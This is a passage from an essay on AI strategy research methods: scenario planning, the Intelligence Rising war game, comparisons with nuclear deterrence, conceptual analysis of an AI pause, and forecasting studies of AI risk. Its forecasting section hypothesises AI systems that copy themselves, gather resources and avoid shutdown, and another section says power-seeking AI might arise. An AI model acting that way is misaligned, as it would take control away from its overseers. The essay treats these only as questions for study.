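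A funder who likes Plan A can't use the story to judge a campaign for it. Suppose the plan would cut the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 15%, and a campaign would raise the chance of its adoption from 10% to 11%. The campaign would then lower the risk by 1% of 35 percentage points, or 0.35 points. But it might instead persuade politicians to accept the pause without the inspections, and the story doesn't cover what happens if governments carry out the plan badly.

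### Games

A scenario's writers decide what every actor does, whereas in a game other people play the roles and may do things the writers would not have thought of.

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI, in 2017. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. A game usually had 8 to 12 players and went as follows:

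1. The players form four teams. Two are governments, the United States and China, and two are technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.
2. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind, such as proposing a treaty or bribing a rival's engineers. It also divides its research effort among possible AI advances, following a chart of which advances depend on which.
3. All the teams commit to their moves before they learn what the others have chosen, and they can keep some moves secret.
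4. A facilitator decides what happens, using judgment, dice, and each team's scores for money and for soft, military and cyber power.
5. Play leads towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team builds it, a roll of the dice helps settle whether it is safe.

The three facilitators, who also co-wrote the paper, reported several recurring patterns. When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it themselves until the end. Teams stole each other's AI models and research secrets so often that players regularly learned in the last turns that they had lost their lead. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from using the new AI. Hurried agreements in the final turns usually failed, and good endings nearly always needed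 cooperation that had begun much earlier.

The games changed the facilitators' views too, making them much more worried that an AI race could start a war and more willing to accept China winning the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries.

None of these patterns is a forecast, and some follow from the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would outrun governments unless the governments acted early, which they thought realistic. The observation that governments were slow and reactive therefore partly reflects that assumption. The dice cause a similar problem. If the designers gave unsafe AI a one-in-three chance at the final roll, about 14 of 43 games would end badly, and we would learn only what odds they had chosen.

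Other patterns reflect who the players were. Most of the games took place in Europe or North America, and at least 39 of the 43 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. The five games at conferences were all at effective altruism events. In these games, the players who acted as China took AI safety at least as seriously as those who acted as the United States, and this helped change the facilitators' minds about a Chinese victory. The players' behavior is good evidence of how people in these circles imagine the Chinese government, but very weak evidence of how that government would act. The facilitators noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

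The 43 games also provide much less evidence than 43 independent trials would, because the same three people designed the game, judged the moves, compared notes and wrote up the results. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the games.

In 2019 the makers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly to jolt the players and partly so that world politics would still look familiar by the end. That pace, which they had not meant as a prediction, turned out closer to what happened than their own estimates.

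Games are much better at exposing mistakes than at predicting events. A player who loses everything because nobody guarded the team's AI model learns of a weakness, and can decide to guard a real model without knowing the exact chance of theft. A rough idea of the chance is enough because the loss would be far worse than the expense of protection. Players can also make such mistakes repeatedly in an afternoon, and strategy researchers seldom get that kind of feedback elsewhere.

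### Historical comparison

The losing side's attacks resemble those described in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta. They argue that the great powers may soon deter one another from using AI to take control of the world, as the United States and the Soviet Union deterred one another from nuclear attack. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction. No country would try to build superintelligence on its own, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or by physically damaging its data centres.

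Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that already gives states reasons to threaten each other's AI projects, and proposing ways to keep it stable. They deny that they are calling for attacks.

A lesson from the past applies now only if whatever produced the outcome then is still present. A researcher has to choose a case that works by the same mechanism, list the conditions that mechanism needed, check whether each one holds today, and drop any lesson whose conditions fail. For nuclear deterrence, the conditions include the following:

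- **Each side could tell roughly what the other had.** The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* finds much of value in Cold War thinking but names this as one of the most obvious limits of the comparison. States can't assume that they will know how far a rival's AI has progressed. In August 2026 forecasters in the United States did not know how much AI was already speeding up work at Anthropic, a company in their own country.
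- **Each side could carry out its threat.** Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND, examined the proposal and found serious shortcomings. One of the three returned to the subject in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calling MAIM useful and thought-provoking but its basic threat not credible, because neither country has the means to carry it out short of nuclear weapons.
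- **Everyone believed in the danger.** After Hiroshima nobody doubted what a nuclear bomb does, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the point that MAIM works only if the important people already believe in it, and there may always be someone who "doesn't get the word".
- **The situation lasted.** Better chips and algorithms keep making powerful AI easier to build, so the same paper expects any such deterrence to be temporary.

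*Against racing to AGI* also warns that a stable standoff could make AI itself more dangerous. Each country would want AI systems that strongly favour it and police its rivals, and training them that way might make them more likely to seek power.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a country with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might invent weapons that make its rivals' nuclear forces useless, so those rivals have a strong reason to threaten sabotage first. This is persuasive, and the players in Intelligence Rising who attacked the leader seem to have reasoned the same way. But in those games the threat did not stop the leader from racing ahead, and the attacks that followed sometimes led to war. The comparison with nuclear deterrence therefore supports the claim that rivals have a reason for sabotage much better than the claim that the threat would keep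 the situation stable.

We may be able to learn less than it seems from even the original case, Cold War deterrence. Deterrence held, but we can't tell from a single case whether it was safe or lucky. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, two Soviet officers whose individual decisions probably prevented nuclear conflict.

A different case would have led to different advice. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that countries have little to fear from their own nuclear weapons but much to fear from their own AI, which might turn on them or help a president become a dictator. That gives each side a reason for restraint that it never had with missiles. He prefers to compare the situation with the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were in constant contact about the fighting even as Soviet spies infiltrated the project to build the atomic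 bomb. But those allies had a common enemy, and the comparison works only if both governments come to see uncontrolled AI as one. People who disagree about whether that will happen will choose different cases, and comparing the cases won't settle the disagreement.

Comparing several past cases can help, especially when the question is narrow, such as how long a deal on AI would last. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that the two START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, together lasted a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undid them, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Two cases are far too few for a base rate (the frequency of an outcome among similar past cases), but they are a reason to distrust any plan that needs an agreement to hold for fifty years. Plan A allows for a decade or two.

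### Conceptual analysis

Conceptual analysis is reasoning about what the options are, what the terms of a debate mean and how the parts of a plan affect each other. After the 2019 paper by Rozendal and colleagues, Convergence Analysis divided strategy research into four components.

- *Mapping the space* means listing the possible actions and their possible consequences. Someone might notice that they could talk to national security officials, and that a melodramatic approach could backfire.
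- *Constructing strategies* means combining actions and putting them in order. Paying for doctorates in biosecurity, recruiting senior scientists and introducing experts to policymakers may achieve more together than separately.
- *Modelling causality* means working out how each combination would lead to the outcomes that matter, and what similar efforts did in the past.
- *Prioritising between strategies* means comparing their expected value and deciding which should get money first.

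Researchers may go back and forth between these components. Before that, they often have to clarify vague ideas, which the AI policy researcher Carrick Flynn calls disentanglement. "Beat China in the race to AGI" is a good example of an idea that needs it. The essayist Gwern, whom the AI Futures Project quotes, asks what the winner would do next. If China is a year behind, the United States could spend that year hacking Chinese projects, selling China the technology, or enjoying the economic growth until China catches up. "Winning" could mean reaching AGI first, staying ahead, or using the lead to change something, and a plan for reaching AGI first may do nothing to achieve the other two.

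Such analysis is most valuable when it finds a crucial consideration that overturns a plan's priorities. The AI Futures Project's plan for a pause is a good example.

The case for a pause is that AI is close to improving itself and an agreement to stop would give safety research the time it needs. If the agreement collapsed, however, there would be less time to react than if nobody had paused, because factories would have gone on making chips and companies would have gone on building data centres. Kokotajlo expects the race would restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as it would otherwise have had, and progress depends heavily on computing power.

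Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% with no deal, 10% if a deal holds and 50% if it collapses. If p is the chance of collapse, the risk with a deal is

10% × (1 − p) + 50% × p = 10% + 40% × p.

This is below 30% only when p is below one half. A planner who had never thought about the chips would have pursued any deal, even one shaky enough to raise the risk.

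The consideration also suggests a remedy. If both countries agree in advance to destroy the data centres built since the deal, a collapse takes them back to roughly where they started. The risk after a collapse is then 30% instead of 50%, and the risk with a deal becomes 10% + 20% × p, where p is the chance of collapse. This is never worse than the 30% risk with no deal. The planner's priority therefore shifts from getting any deal signed to making sure that a failed deal does no harm. Plan A makes this kind of reversibility one of its four principles.

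The same kind of reasoning can undermine the remedy. A government that has just watched a deal collapse, and fears that its rival is racing again, has a strong reason to keep its data centres. If neither side would destroy them, the risk after a collapse goes back up to 50%, and the deal is again worth having only if it will probably hold. A further consideration might reverse the conclusion once more, and nobody doing the analysis can tell whether the latest crucial consideration is the last one. Conceptual analysis is therefore a poor basis for confidence in a plan that can't be undone. It also depends on facts it can't supply, such as whether computing power would grow tenfold or hardly at all during a pause, which is a question for forecasters and engineers.

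### What each method gives a decision-maker

Suppose an official has to decide whether to propose a pause to China. Each method would help with a different part of the decision.

| Method | What it offers | For the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Possibilities | One believable route to a deal, and the discovery that inspectors need technology nobody has finished |
| Games | Mistakes to avoid | Waiting to negotiate until one side is about to win |
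| Historical comparison | Base rates, where there are enough similar cases | Past arms agreements lasted anywhere from two years to a few decades |
| Conceptual analysis | Better questions | What happens to the new data centres if the deal fails? |

The official would still not know p, the chance that the deal collapses. History comes closest to providing an estimate, but it has too few cases. Some decisions don't depend much on p, though. The verification technology would take one or two years to develop, according to Alexander, and Kokotajlo's team estimated that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars. A government could fund the technology now and decide later whether to propose a deal. If it waited for a good estimate of p, it might not have the technology to carry out inspections.

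## What makes predictions better?

People can learn to estimate probabilities such as p, the chance that a deal collapses, more accurately when the question resolves within a year or so. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers helped to lead from 2011 to 2015. It was one of five university groups in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. The agency wanted more accurate forecasts of world events.

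### Training, teams and combining forecasts

The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions to measure what each technique added. Some took a course of less than an hour that taught them to start from a reference class, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Over four years their Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters, so someone who would have scored 0.20 scored about 0.18. Teams helped more. In the first year, people who shared information and questioned each other's reasoning online were about 23% more accurate than people who worked alone. The researchers then put the most accurate 2% into teams together. These were the first superforecasters, and as a group they stayed ahead in later years, so their early success was not just luck.

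Finding skilled forecasters takes time. In Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a former participant writes that it takes around 100 different questions to tell them from lucky ones, and that the project needed nine months to collect enough questions.

The average of a group's forecasts always scores at least as well as the group's members do on average. Suppose one person gives an event a 60% chance, another gives it 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085. The average of their forecasts, 75%, scores 0.0625. The difference of 0.0225 is the variance of the two forecasts (0.15²). The same rule holds for any group and either outcome, whether the question is about next week or next century. But the average forecast can still be poor, because averaging doesn't remove a mistake that everyone makes.

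The project also improved on the plain average by pushing it towards 0% or 100%. Suppose three people start undecided, each learns a different fact, and each arrives at 70%. Each fact multiplies the odds by 7/3, so somebody who knew all three would put the odds at 12.7 to 1, or 93%. If all three people had read the same newspaper article, though, the right combined answer would still be 70%. People who forecast AI risk have mostly read the same arguments, so pushing their average towards 0% or 100% would be a mistake.

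Most of this evidence comes from short-term questions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* points out that research on human forecasting mainly covers geopolitical events up to two years ahead. In one long-running comparison of superforecasters with other people, the average question was open for 214 days.

The techniques carry over to longer-range questions to different degrees. The arithmetic of averaging forecasts works over any time span. Training carries over less well, because much of it teaches forecasters to use reference classes, and there is no good one for the loss of control over AI. Choosing forecasters by their record hardly carries over at all, because it takes ten years to see how well they answered ten-year questions. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that gains from better methods might be modest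 and reach only one to five years ahead, but argue that they would still save a massive number of lives on average. That is plausible for a plan that people revise every year, but much less so for one they can't change.

### Looking for cruxes

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together, often with a neutral moderator, to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with AI risk in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. It also recruited 11 people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism.

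Over the eight-week project, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on a forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view and look for cruxes. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into questions, nearly all of which resolve by 2030, and asked everyone how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the risk.

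At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. The question covered extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Some accounts of the study, including Lohn's, use the starting figures.

Even this small movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4, which came out just before the project. Only one mentioned something closer to an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

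When asked for the other side's best arguments, both groups in this study gave much the same list as the other side did. The two sides therefore probably understood each other, although some readers had suspected otherwise after the XPT.

The table shows some of the possible cruxes. The starting medians for comparison are 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
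|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster's estimate of the risk reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year or more | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
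| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

The first of these was the best for narrowing the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues show how it would work for one typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. They start 22.7 percentage points apart. If testers find the dangerous abilities, the sceptic moves to 0.22% and the other to 30.5%, so the gap grows to about 30.3 points. If testers don't find them by 2030, the gap shrinks to about 19.2. The two people together give the discovery a 22% chance, so the gap they should expect is

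0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

The best crux that 22 people found in two months would close about one point of a 22.7-point gap, mostly because the concerned participant would lower their risk estimate after several years without bad news.

A sceptic's low estimate of the risk limits how much they can expect to learn from new evidence. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also think there is more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise it to 1%, because 10% × 1% is already 0.1%. The sceptics could raise their estimates a lot only in response to events they thought very unlikely.

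For each group, the most informative event that could happen by 2030 was a change of mind among people like themselves. If the safety researchers had changed their minds, the concerned group would have changed its view a lot and the median sceptic not at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change in their peers' opinions as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable for an individual, but an outsider learns nothing about what the evidence would be.

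The mathematics question asked whether AI would solve one of a short list of famous problems, such as those with a Millennium Prize, by 2030. Neither group gave this more than a 20% chance, and the sceptics thought it more likely than the concerned group did. By their own answers, a solution would barely change either group's view of AI's dangers. They did not expect even such dramatic progress to settle their disagreement, though people often assume it would.

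The project did clarify what the two groups disagreed about. Both thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic, 88% for the median concerned participant). Their estimates of the chance of some terrible outcome from AI over the next thousand years were also close, at 30% and 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Planners can therefore see that the dispute is largely about speed and whether society will have time to react.

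Nobody knows yet whether the project made anyone's forecasts more accurate, because most of its questions resolve in 2030. Its failure to bring the two sides to agreement was not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that among researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations in their own fields, about 34% said somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

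### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasters in a tournament try harder when they know their forecasts will be graded, but nobody can grade a forecast for 2100 in time to pay them for it. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way around this. The organiser recruits people with strong records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and look for the truth does best by doing the same.

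The method's weakness is that it rewards any shared answer equally. In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if they agree. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once each expects the others to give one of these answers, none of them gains by giving a different one. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, they can win only by answering 500 million too. The method therefore depends on everyone believing that some of the others are conscientious.

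Karger and colleagues tested it in June 2021 on questions that did resolve, asking people to forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices, for the end of that month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three conditions and added a group of superforecasters.

| Group | People | Median error | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | 433 | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
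| Reward for a good Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Reward for matching a panel of superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters, rewarded for a good Brier score | 17 | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

(Errors are in standard deviations from the unrewarded group's average, so lower is better.)

People rewarded by reciprocal scoring did as well as those rewarded by Brier scoring, and both groups beat people who got no reward by a little under 0.2 standard deviations. On a second measure, which included how well people judged their own uncertainty, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the Brier group. The superforecasters' lead over the other rewarded groups was nearly twice as large as the effect of the reward. But they spent about three times as long on the task, so the experiment can't separate their talent from their effort.

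The second study was about forecasting the effects of policies, which an ordinary tournament can't score because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Two teams of a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021. They then estimated the deaths again, assuming in turn that the government immediately adopted each of eleven policies or one of two packages of them. The difference between the two estimates is the policy's predicted effect.

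The word "immediately" matters more than it seems to. Suppose we ask for the chance of an AI catastrophe if the government passes a safety law, and the chance if it doesn't. Governments are more likely to pass such laws when AI looks dangerous. As an invented example, suppose AI is equally likely to turn out alarming or calm, and that without the law the risk of catastrophe is 20% if it is alarming and 2% if it is calm. The law halves the risk in both cases, and the government passes it 80% of the time if AI is alarming and 20% of the time if it is calm.

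- If the law passes, AI is probably alarming, and the risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%.
- If it doesn't pass, AI is probably calm, and the risk is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%.

A perfectly accurate forecaster would give a higher risk with the law than without it, even though the law always reduces the risk. Most participants in the 2023 project seem to have answered its conditional questions this way, and Rosenberg and colleagues warn against treating the answers as judgments of whether an event would be good or bad. Sarma and colleagues' advice to ask forecasters conditional questions is sound only if the question specifies that the policy starts now, for reasons unrelated to the danger.

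The two Covid teams converged, and Karger and colleagues judged that the teams' ranking of the policies held up well in hindsight. This is encouraging, but Karger and colleagues were judging a method they had invented, and the forecasters could draw on centuries of experience with epidemics.

They also list ways the method can go wrong. Forecasters may hold back what they know if they think the other team doesn't know it. The remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams might also agree on their answers, so the organisers have to keep team membership secret.

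A more serious problem for AI risk is that reciprocal scoring rewards accuracy only if each side thinks the other is likely to find the truth. After eight weeks of learning how sceptics think, a concerned participant who had to match a team of them would write down something like 0.12% without believing it. Mixed teams would avoid this, but their median would depend on how many sceptics the organiser had invited. In the XPT, participants also predicted each other's answers, and the forecasts of experts and superforecasters still differed eightfold.

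Comparing people's answers with those of proven forecasters looks more useful for finding good forecasters quickly than for settling what good forecasters disagree about. Someone whose answers match closely is probably good too, and an organiser can learn that in weeks instead of waiting for a hundred questions to resolve.

### Asking a question that means something

Even a well-rewarded forecaster can produce a useless number if the question is unclear. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from its LEAP panel, in which the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. The panellists had read three scenarios. In the slow one, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could make coffee in some homes. In the rapid one, AI wrote prize-worthy novels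 and developed new cures for cancer.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress, and that panellists had no option for less. An employee of the institute replied that panellists were choosing the best match, so anyone who expected less would choose "slow", and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. People who read the same description disagreed about how far it went beyond what AI could already do.

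The second objection was that forecasters in the survey were never asked for a probability. They were asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. Suppose one forecaster is certain that progress will be fairly quick and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of an explosion in AI abilities that everyone would call rapid, and otherwise no progress at all. Both could answer 23%, but the first thinks an explosion is impossible, so a government would want to know which view was behind the answer.

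The blogger titotal took up the criticism, and within a few weeks the institute had corrected the report. It now gives the result as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose each scenario. Forecasters were asked to predict a vote in 2030 because it will produce a definite answer, which makes it possible to reward them for accuracy on a question as vague as how fast AI has progressed. But the resulting number is easy to mistake for a probability of rapid progress. Before using a forecast, a planner should read the question as the forecasters saw it.

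The 2023 project had a similar problem. It asked twice about AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown, once giving people ten minutes to answer and once an hour. The second version also counted findings by organisations similar to METR, which should have made a yes more likely, but the concerned group's median fell from 40% to 25%. People also interpret the same words differently. On reading that an AI has resisted shutdown, a worried person may imagine one that holds off governments, while a sceptic may imagine a laboratory demonstration that only technically meets the definition. This may explain some of the disagreement between the two groups.

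### AI forecasters

The median sceptic spent 80 hours producing forecasts on a few dozen questions. AI systems can answer thousands, and have recently become about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions about the near future.

Since 2024, Metaculus has compared a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. The comparison uses a measure based on the logarithmic score. A gap of 20 points per question means roughly that the professionals gave the actual outcome 1.2 times the probability the bots did, such as 60% instead of 50%. The bots lost by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and 8.9 in the fourth, then by 17.7 and 20.0 in the first half of 2025. Metaculus reported no clear trend at the time. In the spring of 2026, with 173 bots forecasting on 297 questions, the gap nearly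 vanished, and in the summer the professionals led by only 0.26 points, effectively a tie. The margin of error in mid-2025 was more than eight points in each direction, so either side could still have a modest lead despite a tie in one season.

AI systems have also gained on people in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, written in July 2026, notes that humans had taken the first two places in the latest cup and an AI had come third. In September, AI systems took the top two places. Each cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who wins.

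The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate test, ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and half come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which the institute published in July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters and that one ranks above them on the market questions for the first time. In October 2025 the institute had extrapolated the trend and expected parity in November 2026, so its forecast was off by only about four months.

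There are two reasons for caution about this result. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. On the market questions, forecasters see the current market price. None of the more than 500 forecasters on the leaderboard has demonstrably beaten that price, so a system could score well on these questions by copying it.

Live tests like these are slow, so developers often test their systems on past events instead. These tests are prone to *data leakage*, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the system. A model may have read about the outcome during training, or its search tool may return an article with the wrong date. Even a little leakage can make a mediocre system look good. If a system would have a Brier score of 0.15 without leakage but knows the answers to a fifth of the questions, it will score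 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. One experiment found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore an outcome they knew and models that didn't know it.

In 2024 the developers of one system announced that it had beaten the human crowd on 177 past Metaculus questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against the crowd's 0.0952. The result did not replicate on a different set of questions, and the system beat the crowd on the first set only after its developers rescaled its probabilities but not the crowd's.

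Forecasting bots improve through much the same techniques as people do. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots beat plain versions of the same models by 5 to 11 points per question. Most of the winning bots averaged several forecasts, and those that did more research tended to score higher. Adjusting probabilities to correct for past over- or underconfidence also improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The underlying models gained about 0.9 points a month, so choosing a newer model mattered at least as much.

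### Does short-range skill help with strategy?

AI forecasting helps with the parts of a strategy that depend on the next year or two, such as whether a bill will pass, what the next models will be able to do, or how a rival government will respond to an offer. A researcher can now get a competent forecast on such questions at little cost and update it every week. The forecasts can also include reasons, which a planner can check. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) puts the written reasoning of three AI systems next to forecasts by experts and Metaculus users.

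There is no better reason to trust AI systems than people on long-range questions. In the XPT, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to their beliefs about the risks by 2100, and nobody has shown that AI systems differ. Researchers who trained a small model on thousands of short-range questions found that its long-range predictions contradicted each other less. This is an improvement, because contradictory forecasts can't all be right, but the predictions could still be wrong. A model's estimate of AI risk may also reflect little more than what people have written about the subject, in which case including it in an average of forecasts adds no information.

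It takes hundreds of questions about unlikely events to find out whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks, and AI systems answer fast enough to be tested this way. By contrast, the Good Judgment Project needed nine months to find out which of its volunteers could forecast at all. An AI system that passed the test would show that its low probabilities can be trusted for familiar kinds of risk.

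## What has strategy research achieved so far?

Strategy researchers don't have a list of resolved questions, as forecasters do, so people judge them by their successes. To count as a success, an idea should have been new, been correct, and changed what somebody did. A correct idea that everyone already accepts adds nothing. *The Population Bomb* changed what governments did, but its forecast of famine was wrong.

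It is hard to show that an idea changed a decision. An official who reads a paper has usually also read the news, talked to colleagues and watched other countries, and may not know which of these mattered. Somebody else might have had the same idea three years later, in which case the research only made it available three years sooner. If a plan does prevent a catastrophe, it is hard to show that the catastrophe would have happened without it.

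People also remember the ideas that caught on and forget the rest. Suppose researchers propose 100 ideas, ten of them correct, and funders pick ten at random. There is a two-in-three chance that at least one of the funded ideas is correct, and the field could cite it as proof that its methods work. We would need a list of all the ideas proposed to estimate the hit rate, and nobody keeps one. Most of the accounts we have come from insiders. When Bostrom's institute closed, Sandberg wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), and warned that it would "not be unbiased, nor complete".

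### The case for influence

80,000 Hours argues in its review of macrostrategy that the work has a record of influence, and gives three main examples.

- Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who were looking for neglected issues of enormous scale, pioneered the idea that AI systems might be conscious or deserve moral consideration. Anthropic now has "AI welfare" on its agenda.
- The philosophers Will MacAskill and Toby Ord were the first to stress the interests of all future generations when comparing global problems.
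- Researchers such as the economist Yew-Kwang Ng started the field of wild animal welfare by asking whether it offered an unusually large opportunity to do good.

All three ideas changed what some people work on, but it is doubtful that the one about future generations was new. Bostrom had already argued in 2003 that the number of people who might one day live should shape our priorities. We also can't yet say that any of the three is correct. Nobody knows whether any AI system is conscious, and the other two are largely claims about what matters morally, which no event will confirm or refute.

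Rozendal and colleagues (2019) gave different examples of what strategy research has achieved, the realisations that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks. Neither worry was wholly new. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines far cleverer than people, and in 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on limits for genetic engineering. Strategy researchers went further by arguing that these dangers outrank most others, and they persuaded people to pay for work on them. Cremer and Kemp, who are among the field's sharpest critics, put philanthropic funding for institutions working on existential risk at hundreds of millions of dollars in *Democratising Risk* (2024). The bet that AI would become very important looks good so far, since AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, but whether it is an existential risk is still an open question.

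80,000 Hours adds that, partly because of macrostrategy research, people now work on a much wider range of AI risks than misalignment. Some are trying to stop people from using AI to engineer pandemics, and others are measuring how far AI is displacing human influence over society. 80,000 Hours calls this "robustly valuable" because nobody knows which risks will turn out to be real. That is reasonable, though people who move to a new risk leave an old one. AI companies would also probably have noticed the pandemic risk without help from strategists once their models became good at biology. Strategy research deserves more credit for the work on the gradual loss of human influence, because people started it before the danger was visible.

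80,000 Hours promotes this career by recommending it to suitable readers, offering them individual advice and advertising jobs. But it also acknowledges the weaknesses. The footnote that gives its best example of a researcher influencing policy also mentions *The Population Bomb*. Zershaaneh, who announced the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed the lack of feedback among the career's drawbacks, and added that researchers may have less direct influence on decision-makers than people in AI governance or technical safety.

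### From paper to decision

The footnote gives Toby Ord as an encouraging example. He wrote *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, while at the Future of Humanity Institute. The office of the UN Secretary-General then invited him to advise it, and he contributed to a major UN report that called for regulation of AI, new international institutions to govern existential risks, and a laboratory to monitor long-term issues.

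The links from the book to the invitation and from the invitation to the report are solid, but the evidence that Ord influenced the report's proposals is weaker. 80,000 Hours describes them as "in keeping with" his ideas, which would also be true if other advisers had suggested them. A Secretary-General can recommend regulation but can't impose it, so the example doesn't show that any government changed what it did.

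Cremer and Kemp found similar signs of influence in Britain. Boris Johnson mentioned Ord and existential risk while he was prime minister, and *Future Proof*, a think tank's report for British policymakers, echoed the book's advice on AI. Cremer and Kemp have a reason to stress this influence, because they object to a small group having so much power over everyone's future. Their objection would matter little if the group had little influence.

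Strategy research on limiting computing power can be linked to a government decision. In January 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology published two reports on the supply chain for computer chips, arguing that the United States and its allies should use export controls to protect their lead in advanced chips. The center's founding director, Jason Matheny, had earlier worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and he moved to a White House technology post that year. In October 2022 the American government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them.

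The US government might well have issued the 2022 chip rules without the reports or any other strategy research. It had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from many chips in 2019 and 2020. Officials justified the 2022 rules mainly by the danger that China's armed forces would use the technology, a concern that doesn't depend on existential risk.

Even if the reports were decisive, the best-documented case of influence on a government is not clearly a success, because we don't know whether the controls made an existential catastrophe less likely. The controls may give a cautious American company more time to make its systems safe, or they may convince China that it is in a race it must win.

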